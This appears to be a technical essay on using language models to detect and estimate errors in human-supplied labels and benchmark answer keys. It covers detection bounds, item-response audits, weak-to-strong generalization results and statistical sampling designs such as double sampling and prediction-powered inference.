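A label the model rejects is more likely wrong than right only when the model's confidence exceeds the supervisor's accuracy. If 95% of the labels are right, a model that is 95% confident has an even chance of being correct when it disagrees with a label. In the four TRUE datasets, about 13% of the labels are confirmed errors, so the formula gives a 74% chance at 95% confidence and a higher chance at higher confidence. The measured result of "over two-thirds" is close to this. It may be somewhat low, as would happen if the models were overconfident or shared some of the labellers' mistakes.

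A stricter threshold also lowers D. The researchers sorted the disagreements by confidence into five groups of roughly equal size. If the top group corresponds to confidence above 95%, it contains about 36 disagreements, and the confirmed errors among them number about 24, or 4% of all labels, compared with 13% at the lowest threshold.

These probabilities came directly from the models' outputs. Many commercial models don't provide them, and asking a model to state its confidence is a doubtful substitute. Tu and colleagues had their models attach confidence scores to each finding, but they warn that the scores aren't calibrated. Another option is to ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. This easily exposes pure guessing, because a model that chose among four options at random would give the same answer ten times in a row only about once in 262,000 tries.

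But a model can repeat an answer it has no grounds for. Bradley gave GPT-4o, released in 2024, nine reading questions without the passage needed to answer them, and asked each 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three of the nine, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. On one of these, it still preferred that answer when he removed the question and left only the options. Repetition shows how settled an answer is, but the model may have settled on it because of a misconception or the way the option sounds.

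Changing the form of the question removes some of these false signals. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) rotates the options so that the correct answer appears under each letter in turn, and credits a model only if it is right in every rotation. With four options, a model that always picks B will be right in just one rotation, and a model that guesses at random each time has a 1 in 256 chance of being right in all four. Ali also found that a model's mistakes become linked across questions when all questions in a run share a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Repeated samples should therefore use fresh seeds and varied examples.

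The researchers worded the prompt four ways to test whether a model's judgements changed with the phrasing. On the disputed TRUE examples, the kappa for agreement across the four prompts was 0.70 for PaLM 2, 0.57 for GPT-4 and 0.08 for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. Llama 3's verdict on a disputed label therefore depended almost entirely on the wording, and an auditor would have no reason to think it could detect that a particular label was wrong.

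An auditor can expose a model that has memorised the text of a wrong answer by changing the facts of the question. Rotation and rewording won't expose it, because it can recognise that text under any letter. If the auditor alters the numbers in the triangle problem so that the correct area becomes 30, memorising 48 won't help, but a model that can work out the area will still get it right.

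## How the detectable share changes as the capability gap widens

A new model may easily detect a wrong label that its predecessor accepted, so the detectable share, d, has to be estimated again for each new model. The accuracy of the labels and the model is enough to set lower and upper bounds on d. Experiments with models of different strengths help show where d falls between those bounds.

### The lowest and highest possible values of d

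Let a be the share of the supervisor's labels that are right, so that e = 1 − a, and let s be the share of the same questions that the model answers correctly. Suppose there are 100 questions, a is 80% and s is 85%. The model must answer at least 5 of the 20 wrongly labelled questions correctly, because at most 80 of its 85 correct answers can be on correctly labelled questions. It could answer all 20 correctly if its 15 mistakes were all on correctly labelled questions. It therefore gives the correct answer for 25% to 100% of the wrongly labelled questions.

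In general, the share of all labels that are wrong where the model is right lies between

max(0, s − a) and min(s, 1 − a)

If we ignore confidence for now, this share is the detectable rate, D. Dividing D by e gives d. The table shows the lowest possible d when 80% of the labels are right. The highest possible d is 100% in every row.

| Model's accuracy (s) | Capability gap (s − a) | Lowest possible d | d if mistakes are independent |
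|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −20 points | 0% | 60% |
| 80% | 0 | 0% | 80% |
| 85% | 5 points | 25% | 85% |
| 90% | 10 points | 50% | 90% |
| 95% | 15 points | 75% | 95% |
| 99% | 19 points | 95% | 99% |

The lower bound rises because a more accurate model has fewer mistakes left to make. It can miss a wrong label only on a question that it gets wrong itself. A model that is 95% accurate makes 5 mistakes per hundred questions, so it can't miss more than 5 of the 20 wrong labels. Written this way, the bound is

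lowest d = 1 − (1 − s) / (1 − a)

The minimum share of label errors that the model can detect is one minus the ratio of the model's error rate to the labels' error rate, so it depends on both rates and not just the gap between them. If the labels are 80% accurate and the model is 85% accurate, the model can detect at least 25% of the label errors. If the labels are 94% accurate and the model is 99% accurate, the gap is still 5 points, but the minimum is 83%.

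The last column of the table gives d if the model is as accurate on wrongly labelled questions as on the others. The true value of d will usually be lower, because the same questions tend to be hard for both models and supervisors, and studies of correlated errors show that models share many mistakes with each other. For the model with 85% accuracy, a realistic range for d is 25% to 85%.

In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual crowdworkers 75.1%, so the AI must have been right about at least 51% of the crowdworkers' wrong verdicts. For the majority vote, which was 80.6% accurate, that minimum falls to 37%.

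A model can also detect wrong labels without being more accurate than the supervisor overall, as happened on three of the four TRUE datasets. Goel and colleagues consider how a model with 60% accuracy could reach 75% after training on labels from a supervisor with 70% accuracy. They explain that the two models get different questions right, so even before training, the first may be correct on some that its supervisor gets wrong. By the bound above, it must be right on at least a sixth of the supervisor's mistakes to reach 75%.

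Breaking the data down by subject can raise the lower bound. Suppose half of the questions are about history, where the labels are 90% accurate and the model 80%, and half are about mathematics, where the labels are 70% accurate and the model 90%. Overall, the labels are again 80% accurate and the model 85%, which guarantees only that d is at least 25%. But in every hundred mathematics questions, the model must correctly answer at least 20 of the 30 that are mislabeled. Since only 10 in every hundred history questions are mislabeled, those 20 are half of all the wrong labels, so d is at least 50%.

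For true-or-false labels, the disagreement rate, R, is enough to replace the range with a single value. Every disagreement is either a wrong label that the model gets right or a right label that the model gets wrong. The two add up to R, and the first minus the second is s − a, so

D = (R + s − a) / 2

If the labels are 80% accurate, the model is 85% accurate, and the two disagree on 25% of questions, then D is 15% and d is 75%. On questions with more than two options, the formula gives only an upper limit, because some disagreements are between two wrong answers.

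### Lucky answers and errors in the answer key

These bounds count all of the model's correct answers, including lucky guesses, but a model can detect an error only if it believes the correct answer with adequate confidence. Under the same correction for guessing used for the crowdworkers' MMLU scores, a model that scores 85% on four-option questions knows only 80% of the answers, and one that scores 95% knows about 93%. If the labels are 80% accurate, the correction lowers the minimum possible d from 25% to zero for the first model and from 75% to 67% for the second. An auditor can allow for guessing by replacing s with the share of questions that the model answers both correctly and confidently. The supervisor's score needs no such correction, because lucky guesses still produce correct labels.

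Errors in the answer key used to measure s can distort the result in either direction. Suppose 2% of the key's answers are wrong and the model scores 95% against it. If the model answered all the miskeyed questions correctly, the key marked those answers wrong and the model's true accuracy is 97%. If it gave the key's wrong answer to all of them, its true accuracy is 93%. With labels that are 80% accurate, the lowest possible d is then between 65% and 85%. The problem gets worse as models improve. A model that scores 98% against this key may have made no mistakes, in which case its whole measured error rate comes from the key.

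When the labels being audited are the answer key, we can't use a model's score to compare its accuracy with theirs, because the key always scores 100% against itself. Experts have to judge both the model's answers and the labels. About 98% of MMLU's labels seem to be right, so a model's true accuracy would have to be above 98% for the lower bound to exceed zero. The bounds are much more useful for labels with many mistakes, such as those from untrained crowdworkers.

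### Whether stronger models reject a label more often

If a label is wrong and better models are more likely to know the correct answer, models should agree with the label less often as their ability rises. Land and Bikel's *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* uses this pattern to look for wrong labels. It covers 114 models released between 2023 and 2026, from one with 0.8 billion parameters to leading systems, and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks.

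The test describes each item by a curve. The chance that a model chooses the labelled answer starts at a floor for very weak models, changes as ability rises, and levels off at a ceiling for very strong ones:

P(match) = g + (u − g) × σ(k(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and k now stands for how sharply the chance changes with ability. The floor is g and the ceiling is u. The logistic function, σ, rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. A strong enough model should almost always match the label on a sound question, even a very hard one, and almost never match a wrong label, so u is close to 1 in the first case and close to 0 in the second.

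Land and Bikel first estimated each model's ability from items on which better models generally did better. They then fitted the curve to each item twice, once with the ceiling set to 1 and once with it set to 0, and compared the two fits:

Δℓ = ℓ(u = 0) − ℓ(u = 1)

The quantity ℓ is the average log-likelihood, which is higher when the curve assigns higher probability to the answers the models gave. A positive Δℓ means the answers fit better with a label that stronger models increasingly reject.

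The test flagged 874 items, about 5% of those it could analyse. Leaving aside items with no objectively better answer, 98% of the 100 most suspicious labels were wrong, as were 95% of the top 200. Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models rejected the label gave a precision of 91.5% in the top 200, compared with 73.5% when rejections by all models were counted. Rejections by strong models were therefore much better evidence of an error than rejections by models in general.

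The rates by benchmark show what kinds of label these results are about.

| Benchmark | What the label records | Items analysed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Correct option | 165 | 6 (3.6%) |
| MATH, multiple-choice version | Correct option | 4,861 | 21 (0.4%) |
| GSM8K, multiple-choice version | Correct option | 1,296 | 5 (0.4%) |
| JudgeBench | Better of two responses | 241 | 21 (8.7%) |
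| RewardBench | Better of two responses | 2,126 | 86 (4.0%) |
| RewardBench 2 | Best of four responses | 1,373 | 139 (10.1%) |
| RM-Bench | Better of two responses | 9,102 | 596 (6.5%) |

Only 32 of the 874 flagged items come from the three sets of factual questions in the first three rows, so at least 168 of the top 200 must come from the other benchmarks. Many labels in those benchmarks concern the quality of a response rather than a fact, so the 95% precision may not hold for factual labels.

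Land and Bikel also reviewed the most strongly flagged items by hand. In MATH, all 16 had two options that gave the same answer in different notation, so the key was right but a second option was too. In GSM8K, two of the three had a wrong answer in the original dataset. In one of these, two neighbours each eat four apples a day for 30 days, and the key gives the total as 150 instead of 240. A flagged JudgeBench item is about how far a hawk's prey travels as it falls. The correct distance of 209.1 metres is among the options, but the key gives 198.7. The error came from converting an older textbook problem into a question with ten options.

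These precision figures use GPT-5.4's judgements as the reference. It read other models' arguments for and against each label and decided whether the label was right. Its verdicts are not independent of the test, since both rely on strong models' judgements. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking, but the remaining models may share its mistakes.

A question can also look mislabeled when strong models choose a tempting wrong answer, as may have happened with the six GPQA questions. One of them asks for a molecule with a particular kind of symmetry. The answer key lists a large fused-ring molecule, while the models' most common alternative is triisopropyl borate. The curve looks the same whether the strong models are wrong or the key is.

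The test also misses many faulty items. GPT-5.4 judged 81% of the flagged items and 3% of the unflagged ones to be mislabelled or to have no single best answer. That makes about 710 faulty items among the flagged and 550 among the unflagged, so the test found only a little over half. Another 27 items never entered the test because every general-purpose model rejected the label. The researchers inspected these and found that 22 were mislabelled. Because the test picks out wrong labels that stronger models reject more often, the flagged items can't show how d changes with ability across all wrong labels.

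A highly capable model can still miss wrong labels if it has learned them. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that scores other models' responses, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on the preference benchmarks, while similar models agreed with 38%. Its training may have included the benchmark data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to that kind of benchmark.

### Asking models to find errors in MMLU

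Another approach is to ask a model directly whether a question is faulty. In 2024, Gema and colleagues had four models classify MMLU-Redux questions as "ok" or "not ok". They tried several prompts, some with worked examples or instructions to reason step by step, and others with passages retrieved from Wikipedia or a collection of web pages. In the table, recall is the share of faulty questions that the model classified as "not ok". Precision is the share of questions classified as "not ok" that were faulty. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

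| Model | Recall with examples and reasoning | F1 | Highest recall with retrieved passages | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.9% | 24.0% | 83.9% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.7% | 31.7% | 57.1% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 29.3% | 35.0% | 27.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24.9% | 23.2% | 28.5% | 22.4% |

Claude 3 Opus found most of the faults when given passages to consult, but it also rejected many sound questions. Judging from its recall and F1, only about one in six of its rejections was right, though this estimate is rough because the scores seem to be averages over subjects. On a set where 8.6% of the questions are faulty, rejecting every question would have given perfect recall and an F1 of about 16%.

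These results don't give a value for d, because "not ok" covers unclear questions as well as wrong labels. They may also understate what the models could detect, since a model that is poor at judging whether a question is faulty can still give the correct answer where the label is wrong. GPT-4 Turbo's answers, for instance, contradicted the key on most of the faulty virology questions.

More recent models still miss many errors in related tasks. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, given a few examples, reached an F1 of 43.8% at finding sentences with factual errors and 52.0% at finding the wrong words. The paper suggests that current models can find most errors that conflict with the surrounding text, and it attributes the remaining difficulty to missing or unused world knowledge. These scores aren't comparable with those from 2024,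 because the tasks differ and F1 depends on how common errors are. Rerunning the MMLU-Redux test on current models, with wrong keys scored separately from unclear questions, would measure progress better.

### Larger models trained on a weaker model's labels

A model that can detect wrong labels may still stop giving the correct answers after training on them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this with models from the GPT-4 family. The largest used about ten million times as much computing power in its initial training as the smallest. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a larger model on those labels and tested it against the correct answers. For comparison, they also trained the larger model directly on correct labels.

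The researchers measured how much of the difference between the two models the larger one recovered:

performance gap recovered = (accuracy after training on weak labels − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy after training on correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

For example, if the supervisor is 60% accurate and the larger model would reach 90% with correct labels, then a larger model that reaches 75% with the supervisor's labels has recovered half of the gap. The supervisor gets 40 of every 100 questions wrong, and by the bound above, the larger model must get at least 15 of those right.

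On 22 language tasks converted to questions with two possible answers, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. With the same supervisor, larger models recovered less of the gap, and with the weakest supervisors they recovered almost none. When predicting which chatbot responses people would prefer, models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

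Burns and colleagues also measured how often the trained model agreed with its supervisor on new examples. A model that made no mistakes would agree only when the supervisor was right, so its agreement rate would equal the supervisor's accuracy. Actual agreement was often noticeably higher, which means the larger models copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. But the larger the model, the fewer mistakes it copied, even though training rewarded imitation and it had more capacity to imitate. On questions with two possible answers, a model that doesn't copy a mistake is right, so the larger models were right on more of the questions their supervisors got wrong.

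This finding supports the expectation that d rises with the gap, but the result depends on how long training lasts. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data, as the model began to fit the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap. A developer couldn't do this in practice, because finding that moment requires the correct answers. The researchers expect that a model with unlimited data and training would imitate its supervisor perfectly. Counting the supervisor's mistakes that a model still avoids after training can therefore understate what it knew beforehand.

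An added term in the training objective reduced the copying by reinforcing the model's own confident predictions, even where these contradicted the labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest model, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The gain came mainly from the model copying fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, so the larger model must already have had much of the relevant knowledge.

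Language models may copy human mistakes more easily than those of a small model. They learn from large amounts of human writing, including popular misconceptions, and Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be good at representing human behaviour. The models in their experiments had less opportunity to learn how a particular small model goes wrong. In preliminary tests with artificial mistakes, the larger model did better when the mistakes were hard to imitate. The decline in copying that Burns and colleagues saw in 2023 may therefore not hold for a current model trained on people's labels.

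### When failing to fit the labels is a good sign

A model that doesn't fully reproduce its supervisor's labels after training may have resisted the supervisor's mistakes or simply failed to learn. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the failure is a gain. They studied predictions of numbers, such as a molecule's solubility, and measured error as the average squared difference from the true value. The "misfit" is the average squared difference between the trained model's predictions and the supervisor's labels. Their main theorem is

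model's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the model's error is at most 6.

The proof treats each possible set of predictions as a point, and the sets the model can learn as a region. Training takes the model to the point in this region nearest to the supervisor's labels. If the region is convex (has no dents) and contains the truth, the lines from that nearest point to the labels and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the labels to the truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the nearest point to each of them.

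This argument requires several assumptions:

- The model predicts numbers, and training minimises the squared error.
- The set of functions that the model can learn is convex, which means that a weighted average of any two of them also belongs to the set. This holds if training adjusts only a network's last linear layer, but generally not if it adjusts the whole network.
- The true function belongs to that set.
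- Training finds the best fit to the supervisor's labels over all possible data.

A second theorem relaxes the last two assumptions but adds error terms, which shrink as the model comes closer to being able to represent the truth and as the amount of data grows. These terms can matter in practice. In one experiment, Charikar and colleagues trained a model to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat, using labels from eight weaker models. With the best supervisor, the main theorem would have limited the error to 0.90, but the actual error was 1.07. Even so, subtracting the misfit from each supervisor's error correctly identified the supervisor that led to the most accurate model.

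The result depends heavily on the truth being within the model's reach. When the researchers instead had the better model label data for the worse one, the misfit matched how much less accurate the trained model was than its supervisor. Like the disagreement rate, R, misfit therefore measures how far two sets of answers differ without showing which is right. An auditor needs separate evidence that the model is the better of the two before treating disagreement as improvement.

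Factual labelling is closer to classification, the task of choosing among fixed answers, which Charikar and colleagues did not cover. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to the standard training objective for classifiers. When the set of learnable functions isn't convex, they consider weighted combinations of several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks to zero as the number of models grows. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds for classification and advises against training for too long, because a strong model can overfit the weak labels.

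Two supervisors with the same accuracy can also pass on different amounts of error. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that the amount depends on how much of the supervisor's error the model can represent. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two cases, but the trained model's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second. Training filters out most of the supervisors' error in the first case because the model can't reproduce it, whereas in the second the model inherits the error.

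The gain in these theorems comes from a limit on what the model can learn. A model flexible enough to reproduce every label would have no misfit, so the theorems would guarantee no improvement. Larger models copied fewer mistakes in the 2023 experiments, but they are also more flexible, so the theory gives no reason to expect that this will always happen. The lower bound on d doesn't have this weakness, because it compares the labels with the model's answers, however the model learned them. But the bound falls if training on the labels makes the model less accurate.

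### Better models and harder questions

On a fixed set of questions with unchanged labels, the error rate e stays the same, while the detectable share of errors, d, tends to rise as models improve. The detectable rate, D, rises with d but cannot exceed e. The share d may level off below 100% because some wrong labels repeat mistakes common in training data, some models have memorised the answer key, and some facts are too poorly documented for a better model to recover from its training data.

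As a model improves, developers look for harder training questions, because it learns little from those it already answers correctly. Supervisors make more mistakes on harder questions, and checking takes longer, so e rises. d can also fall at first, because the model is less accurate on the new questions too. The following invented figures show how the two changes combine.

| Questions and model | Error rate (e) | Detectable share (d) | Detectable rate (D) |
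|---|---|---|---|
| Old questions, older model | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| Old questions, newer model | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Harder questions, newer model | 20% | 50% | 10% |

Only the model changes between the first two rows, and D gets close to its ceiling of 5%. In the third row, the newer model detects a smaller share of the wrong labels than before, but there are four times as many of them, so D more than doubles. If a later model could detect 90% of the wrong labels on the harder questions, D would reach 18% even if the supervisors made no new mistakes. Something similar may have happened with FrontierMath, since its problems were too hard for the models of 2024 and an AI-assisted review in 2026 flagged errors in many of them.

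The accuracy bounds are least informative just after a switch to harder questions. If the labels on the new questions are 80% accurate and the model is 70% accurate, d could be anything from 0% to 100%. The lower bound rises above zero only once the model is more accurate than the supervisor on those questions. The model's lead on older, easier questions can't be used to raise the bound, because the model's accuracy and the supervisor's may have fallen by different amounts.

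## Estimating the rate for a given set of labels

The accuracy bounds on d are often too wide to act on. To get a usable estimate, an auditor needs experts to review some of the labels, and using the stronger model's answers can keep the number they review down to a few hundred.

### The procedure

1. Write down what counts as a wrong label before anyone sees the results. The rules should cover rounding, facts that change over time and questions without a clear answer. Choose the model, decide whether it may search the web, and set the confidence it must reach, for example 90%.
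2. Have the model answer every question before it sees any label, since it might otherwise adopt the label or look for reasons to object to it. Ask each question several times, with the wording and the order of the options changed, and record how often each answer appears.
3. Compare the answers with the labels. Count a label as rejected if the model reaches the confidence threshold on a different answer, and as accepted otherwise, even if the model was only unsure. All the detectable label errors are then among the rejected labels.
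4. Draw a random sample from each group and shuffle the two samples together, so that reviewers can't tell which group a question came from.
5. Have at least two experts answer each sampled question independently, with access to sources but not to the label or the model's answer. Where the experts, the label and the model don't all agree, the experts weigh the competing answers without knowing who gave which. They then record whether the label is right, wrong or impossible to judge, and whether the model was right.
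6. Calculate the rates in each group and weight them by the size of the group. Report them with their intervals, the model, the threshold and the number of questions that the experts couldn't judge.

With R as the share of labels that the model rejects, the calculation in the last step is

D = R × (detectable errors found ÷ rejected labels reviewed)

e = R × (wrong labels found ÷ rejected labels reviewed) + (1 − R) × (wrong labels found ÷ accepted labels reviewed)

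d = D / e

The result applies to whatever produced the answers in step 2. Nahum and colleagues found that averaging over more models and prompts improved error detection, but a d measured that way applies to the whole combination. Any one of the models would probably detect fewer errors on its own.

### An invented case

Suppose a supervisor has labelled 10,000 questions and the model rejects 1,200 of the labels, so R is 12%. These numbers and the review results in the table are invented. For simplicity, suppose also that the experts can judge every label.

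| Group | Labels | Reviewed | Wrong, and the model is right | Wrong, and the model is wrong or unsure | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 1,200 | 200 | 110 | 20 | 70 |
| Accepted | 8,800 | 300 | 0 | 6 | 294 |

Each reviewed label represents 6 labels in the rejected group or about 29 in the accepted group. The 110 detectable errors therefore represent 660 labels, so D is 6.6%. All 130 wrong labels in the rejected sample represent 780 labels, and the 6 in the accepted sample represent about 176, for a total of about 956. So e is about 9.6%, and d is 660 / 956, or about 69%.

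Pooling the two samples without weights would give 136 wrong labels out of 500, or 27%. That is almost three times too high, because the auditor reviewed one in six of the rejected labels but only one in 29 of the accepted ones.

The estimate depends heavily on the six errors found in the accepted sample. A seventh would raise it by 29 wrong labels. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval for 6 errors in 300, a type of interval Nahum and colleagues used for their datasets, runs from 0.7% to 4.3%, so the model may have missed about 65 to 380 wrong labels. The next table compares the full intervals with those that would remain if the auditor reviewed all 1,200 rejected labels and found the same proportions.

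| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval | Interval after reviewing every rejected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 6.6% | 5.7% to 7.4% | None, since D is then known |
| e | 9.6% | 8.2% to 11.7% | 8.4% to 11.6% |
| d | 69% | 56% to 79% | 57% to 78% |

The thousand extra reviews would make the estimate of D precise but hardly improve the estimates of e and d. If the auditor instead reviewed 300 more accepted labels and found another 6 errors, uncertainty about the accepted labels alone would still leave d between 61% and 76%. An auditor who needs only D doesn't have to review any accepted labels.

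The full intervals for e and d combine the sampling uncertainty from both samples but don't account for experts' mistakes.

### Double sampling

The procedure is a version of double sampling, which Tenenbein proposed in a series of papers that began in 1970, as Evans, Guttman and colleagues recount. A cheap method that sometimes makes mistakes classifies every item, and an accurate but expensive method classifies a random subsample. The subsample shows how often the cheap method errs in each direction, and correcting its total requires both rates. Here the model is the cheap method and the experts are the expensive one. Tenenbein's subsample comes from the whole set, whereas the auditor in the invented case sampled the rejected and accepted labels separately.

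How much the model helps depends on how well its rejections predict the experts' verdicts. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a variance formula that can be rearranged to show what n expert reviews are worth when a model has judged all N items:

1 / n* = (1 − ρ²) / n + ρ² / N

Here n* is the number of reviews that would give the same precision without the model, and ρ is the correlation between the model's judgements and the experts'. In one of Kim's examples, ρ² is 0.7 and a model rates 2,000 items, so 65 expert ratings give as precise an estimate as 200 would without the model. In the invented case, ρ² is about 0.48, and 500 randomly chosen reviews are equivalent to about 930.

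More model judgements can't replace the experts entirely. As N grows, the number of expert reviews needed falls towards a minimum of (1 − ρ²) × n*. With ρ² at 0.48, the auditor needs at least 52% of the reviews that an audit without a model would take.

Another way to estimate the model's error rate is to have it judge every label twice and infer the rate from its inconsistencies. Bekmetjev, VanBruggen and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation*, studied this approach for medical tests and found that it often gave more precision than double sampling for the same budget. But they assumed that a test that errs once on a patient is no more likely than usual to err on that patient again. This method would miss repeated mistakes, which language models often make.

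### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the model's total and uses the expert reviews to correct it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few reliable measurements. For label errors, the estimate is

e = R + (wrong labels accepted − right labels rejected) / labels reviewed

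Suppose the auditor in the invented case had reviewed 500 labels drawn at random from the whole set. About 60 would be rejected labels, 21 of them right, and about 440 would be accepted labels, 9 of them wrong. The correction is (9 − 21) / 500, or −2.4 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 12% to 9.6%.

The estimate is unbiased even if the model is poor, because the reviews measure the model's average error. A better model makes the interval narrower. In one of Angelopoulos and colleagues' applications, showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 human-labelled images with this method and 449 without it. When Angelopoulos and colleagues instead treated the machine's predictions as true, as an auditor does by reporting R as the error rate, the intervals missed the true value in every application.

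Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that survey statisticians have used the same formula for averages since the 1970s. When the model is inaccurate, the formula can give a wider interval than the expert reviews would alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the model's judgements a weight, which falls towards zero as they become less informative. In the invented case, the best weight is about 0.63. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that for yes-or-no judgements, the best weight gives the lowest variance achievable with large samples.

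The table compares four ways to use 500 expert reviews on the invented labels. The margins come from a symmetric approximation, which is good enough for comparing designs.

| Use of 500 expert reviews | 95% margin for e |
|---|---|
| Random sample, ignoring the model | ±2.5 points |
| Random sample, original prediction-powered inference | ±2.1 points |
| Random sample, double sampling or PPI++ | ±1.8 points |
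| 200 rejected and 300 accepted labels, sampled separately | ±1.5 points |

Sampling the two groups separately works best here because the auditor can choose how many labels to review in each. The model gives every label in a group the same verdict, so prediction-powered inference adds nothing further unless it also uses the model's confidence.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found that even with confidence scores, correcting the estimate adds little once items are binned by score. They sorted items into ten bins by a model's score and had people label a random sample from each. Adding the best fixed correction reduced the average squared error by only 1% to 5% in their main tests. They recommend starting with such bins and reviewing the same proportion of items in each.

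For the invented labels, the same proportion would mean reviewing only 60 rejected labels, and the margin for D would rise from about 0.8 to 1.5 points. It makes sense to review more rejected labels than that, while still reviewing enough accepted ones. Liu and colleagues found that unequal samples can increase the error when too few reviews go to items on which the model seems confident but is often wrong. It is also safer to fix the sample sizes in advance. When Liu and colleagues chose them after a pilot review and pooled the pilot labels with the rest, nominal 95% intervals in one set of tests contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

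Another shortcut is to borrow r and f, the shares of wrong and right labels that the model rejects, from an earlier audit. The equation for R then gives

e = (R − f) / (r − f)

In the invented case, r is about 82% and f about 4.6%, which gives 9.6% again. But if the auditor took an f of 8% from a harder dataset, the estimate would drop to 5.4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this kind of correction becomes unstable when the judge discriminates poorly, which here means that r and f are close. Chen and colleagues proved that the correction is less precise than prediction-powered inference, even when the rates are measured on the right dataset.

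### Signs that the review has gone wrong

All of these methods treat the experts' verdicts as correct. The next table shows how three faults in the review would change the results of the invented case.

| Review | D | e | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 6.6% | 9.6% | 69% |
| Reviewers defer to the model | 7.8% | 9.9% | 79% |
| Reviewers uphold wrong labels that the model corrected | 4.8% | 7.8% | 62% |
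| Auditor counts unclear questions as errors | 8.4% | 11.4% | 74% |

In the second row, reviewers can see the model's answer. They side with it on 20 of the 70 correct labels it rejected, and they miss 3 of the 6 errors among the labels it accepted because it raised no objection. The error rate barely changes, so it doesn't reveal the problem, but d rises by ten points. An auditor can test for this by showing the model's answer to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers. If they side with the model more often than the others do, the auditor should count only the blind verdicts. The auditor can also test for it by including some questions with known answers on which the model is confidently wrong.

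In the third row, the reviewers know less than the model and uphold 30 of the 110 wrong labels that it corrected. The auditor then counts those 30 detections as false alarms. This may be happening if reviewers disagree with each other, if they do poorly on questions with known answers, or if a more capable model appears to reject more correct labels than its predecessor did. Weak reviewing may partly explain why FrontierMath's second reviews found so few errors in 2024.

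Weak reviewers may need to read the model's argument to recognise that the model is right, but reading it makes them more likely to defer to the model. As a compromise, the auditor can record their blind verdicts, show them the case for each answer without saying where it came from, and record their verdicts again. If many verdicts change, the auditor should have someone more expert check those questions, or report the results from both rounds. *Interval estimation for a proportion using a double-sampling scheme* proposes intervals for the case where both classifiers make mistakes, but these can't correct for misconceptions that reviewers share with the supervisor.

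Reviewers can also reject right labels, and even a few such mistakes among the accepted labels can distort the estimate a lot. If reviewers wrongly rejected just 1% of the accepted labels that were right, about 3 of the 6 errors would be false. Without those, e would be 8.7% and d would be 76%. Checking every error found among the accepted labels a second time takes little time and makes the least certain part of the estimate more reliable.

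In the last row of the table, 30 of the 70 rejected labels that seemed right belong to questions with no clear answer, and the auditor counts them as errors that the model detected. One sign of this problem is that reviewers reject the label but can't agree on a replacement. Reviewers agreed on the suggested replacement for only 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet images that Northcutt and colleagues counted as errors. For 597 images a majority thought both labels applied, for 293 a majority thought neither did, and for 598 there was no majority. Counting only the 1,428 and the 293 as errors lowers the error rate from 5.8% to 3.4%.

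### Two rough estimates

Without a new review, published figures allow only rough estimates. The two estimates below are for very different kinds of labels, and their ranges are judgements about what is plausible, not confidence intervals.

A curated answer key for exam-style questions probably has an error rate of 1% to 4%. MMLU's is about 2%, and physicians thought 2.9% of the MedQA labels were probably wrong. The accuracy bounds barely constrain d for a key this accurate.

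There is little direct evidence on d. In 2024 GPT-4 Turbo contradicted the key on most of the faulty virology questions, and in 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found 54% of the known issues in a set of bioinformatics tasks. A leading model that hasn't memorised the key might detect 50% to 90% of the errors. If e is 2% and d is 70%, D is 1.4%. The low ends of both ranges give 0.5%, and the high ends give 3.6%. Vendrow and colleagues corrected 0.8% of the labels in older text benchmarks, which fits this range. The estimate doesn't apply to keys like the one for Humanity's Last Exam, which seems to have a far higher error rate.

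*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports that highly skilled non-experts answered 34% of the graduate-level questions in the full GPQA set correctly, although they had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes on average. If they had been supplying labels, about 66% would have been wrong. Up to 5% of GPQA's answer keys could also be wrong, which would put the error rate between 61% and 71%.

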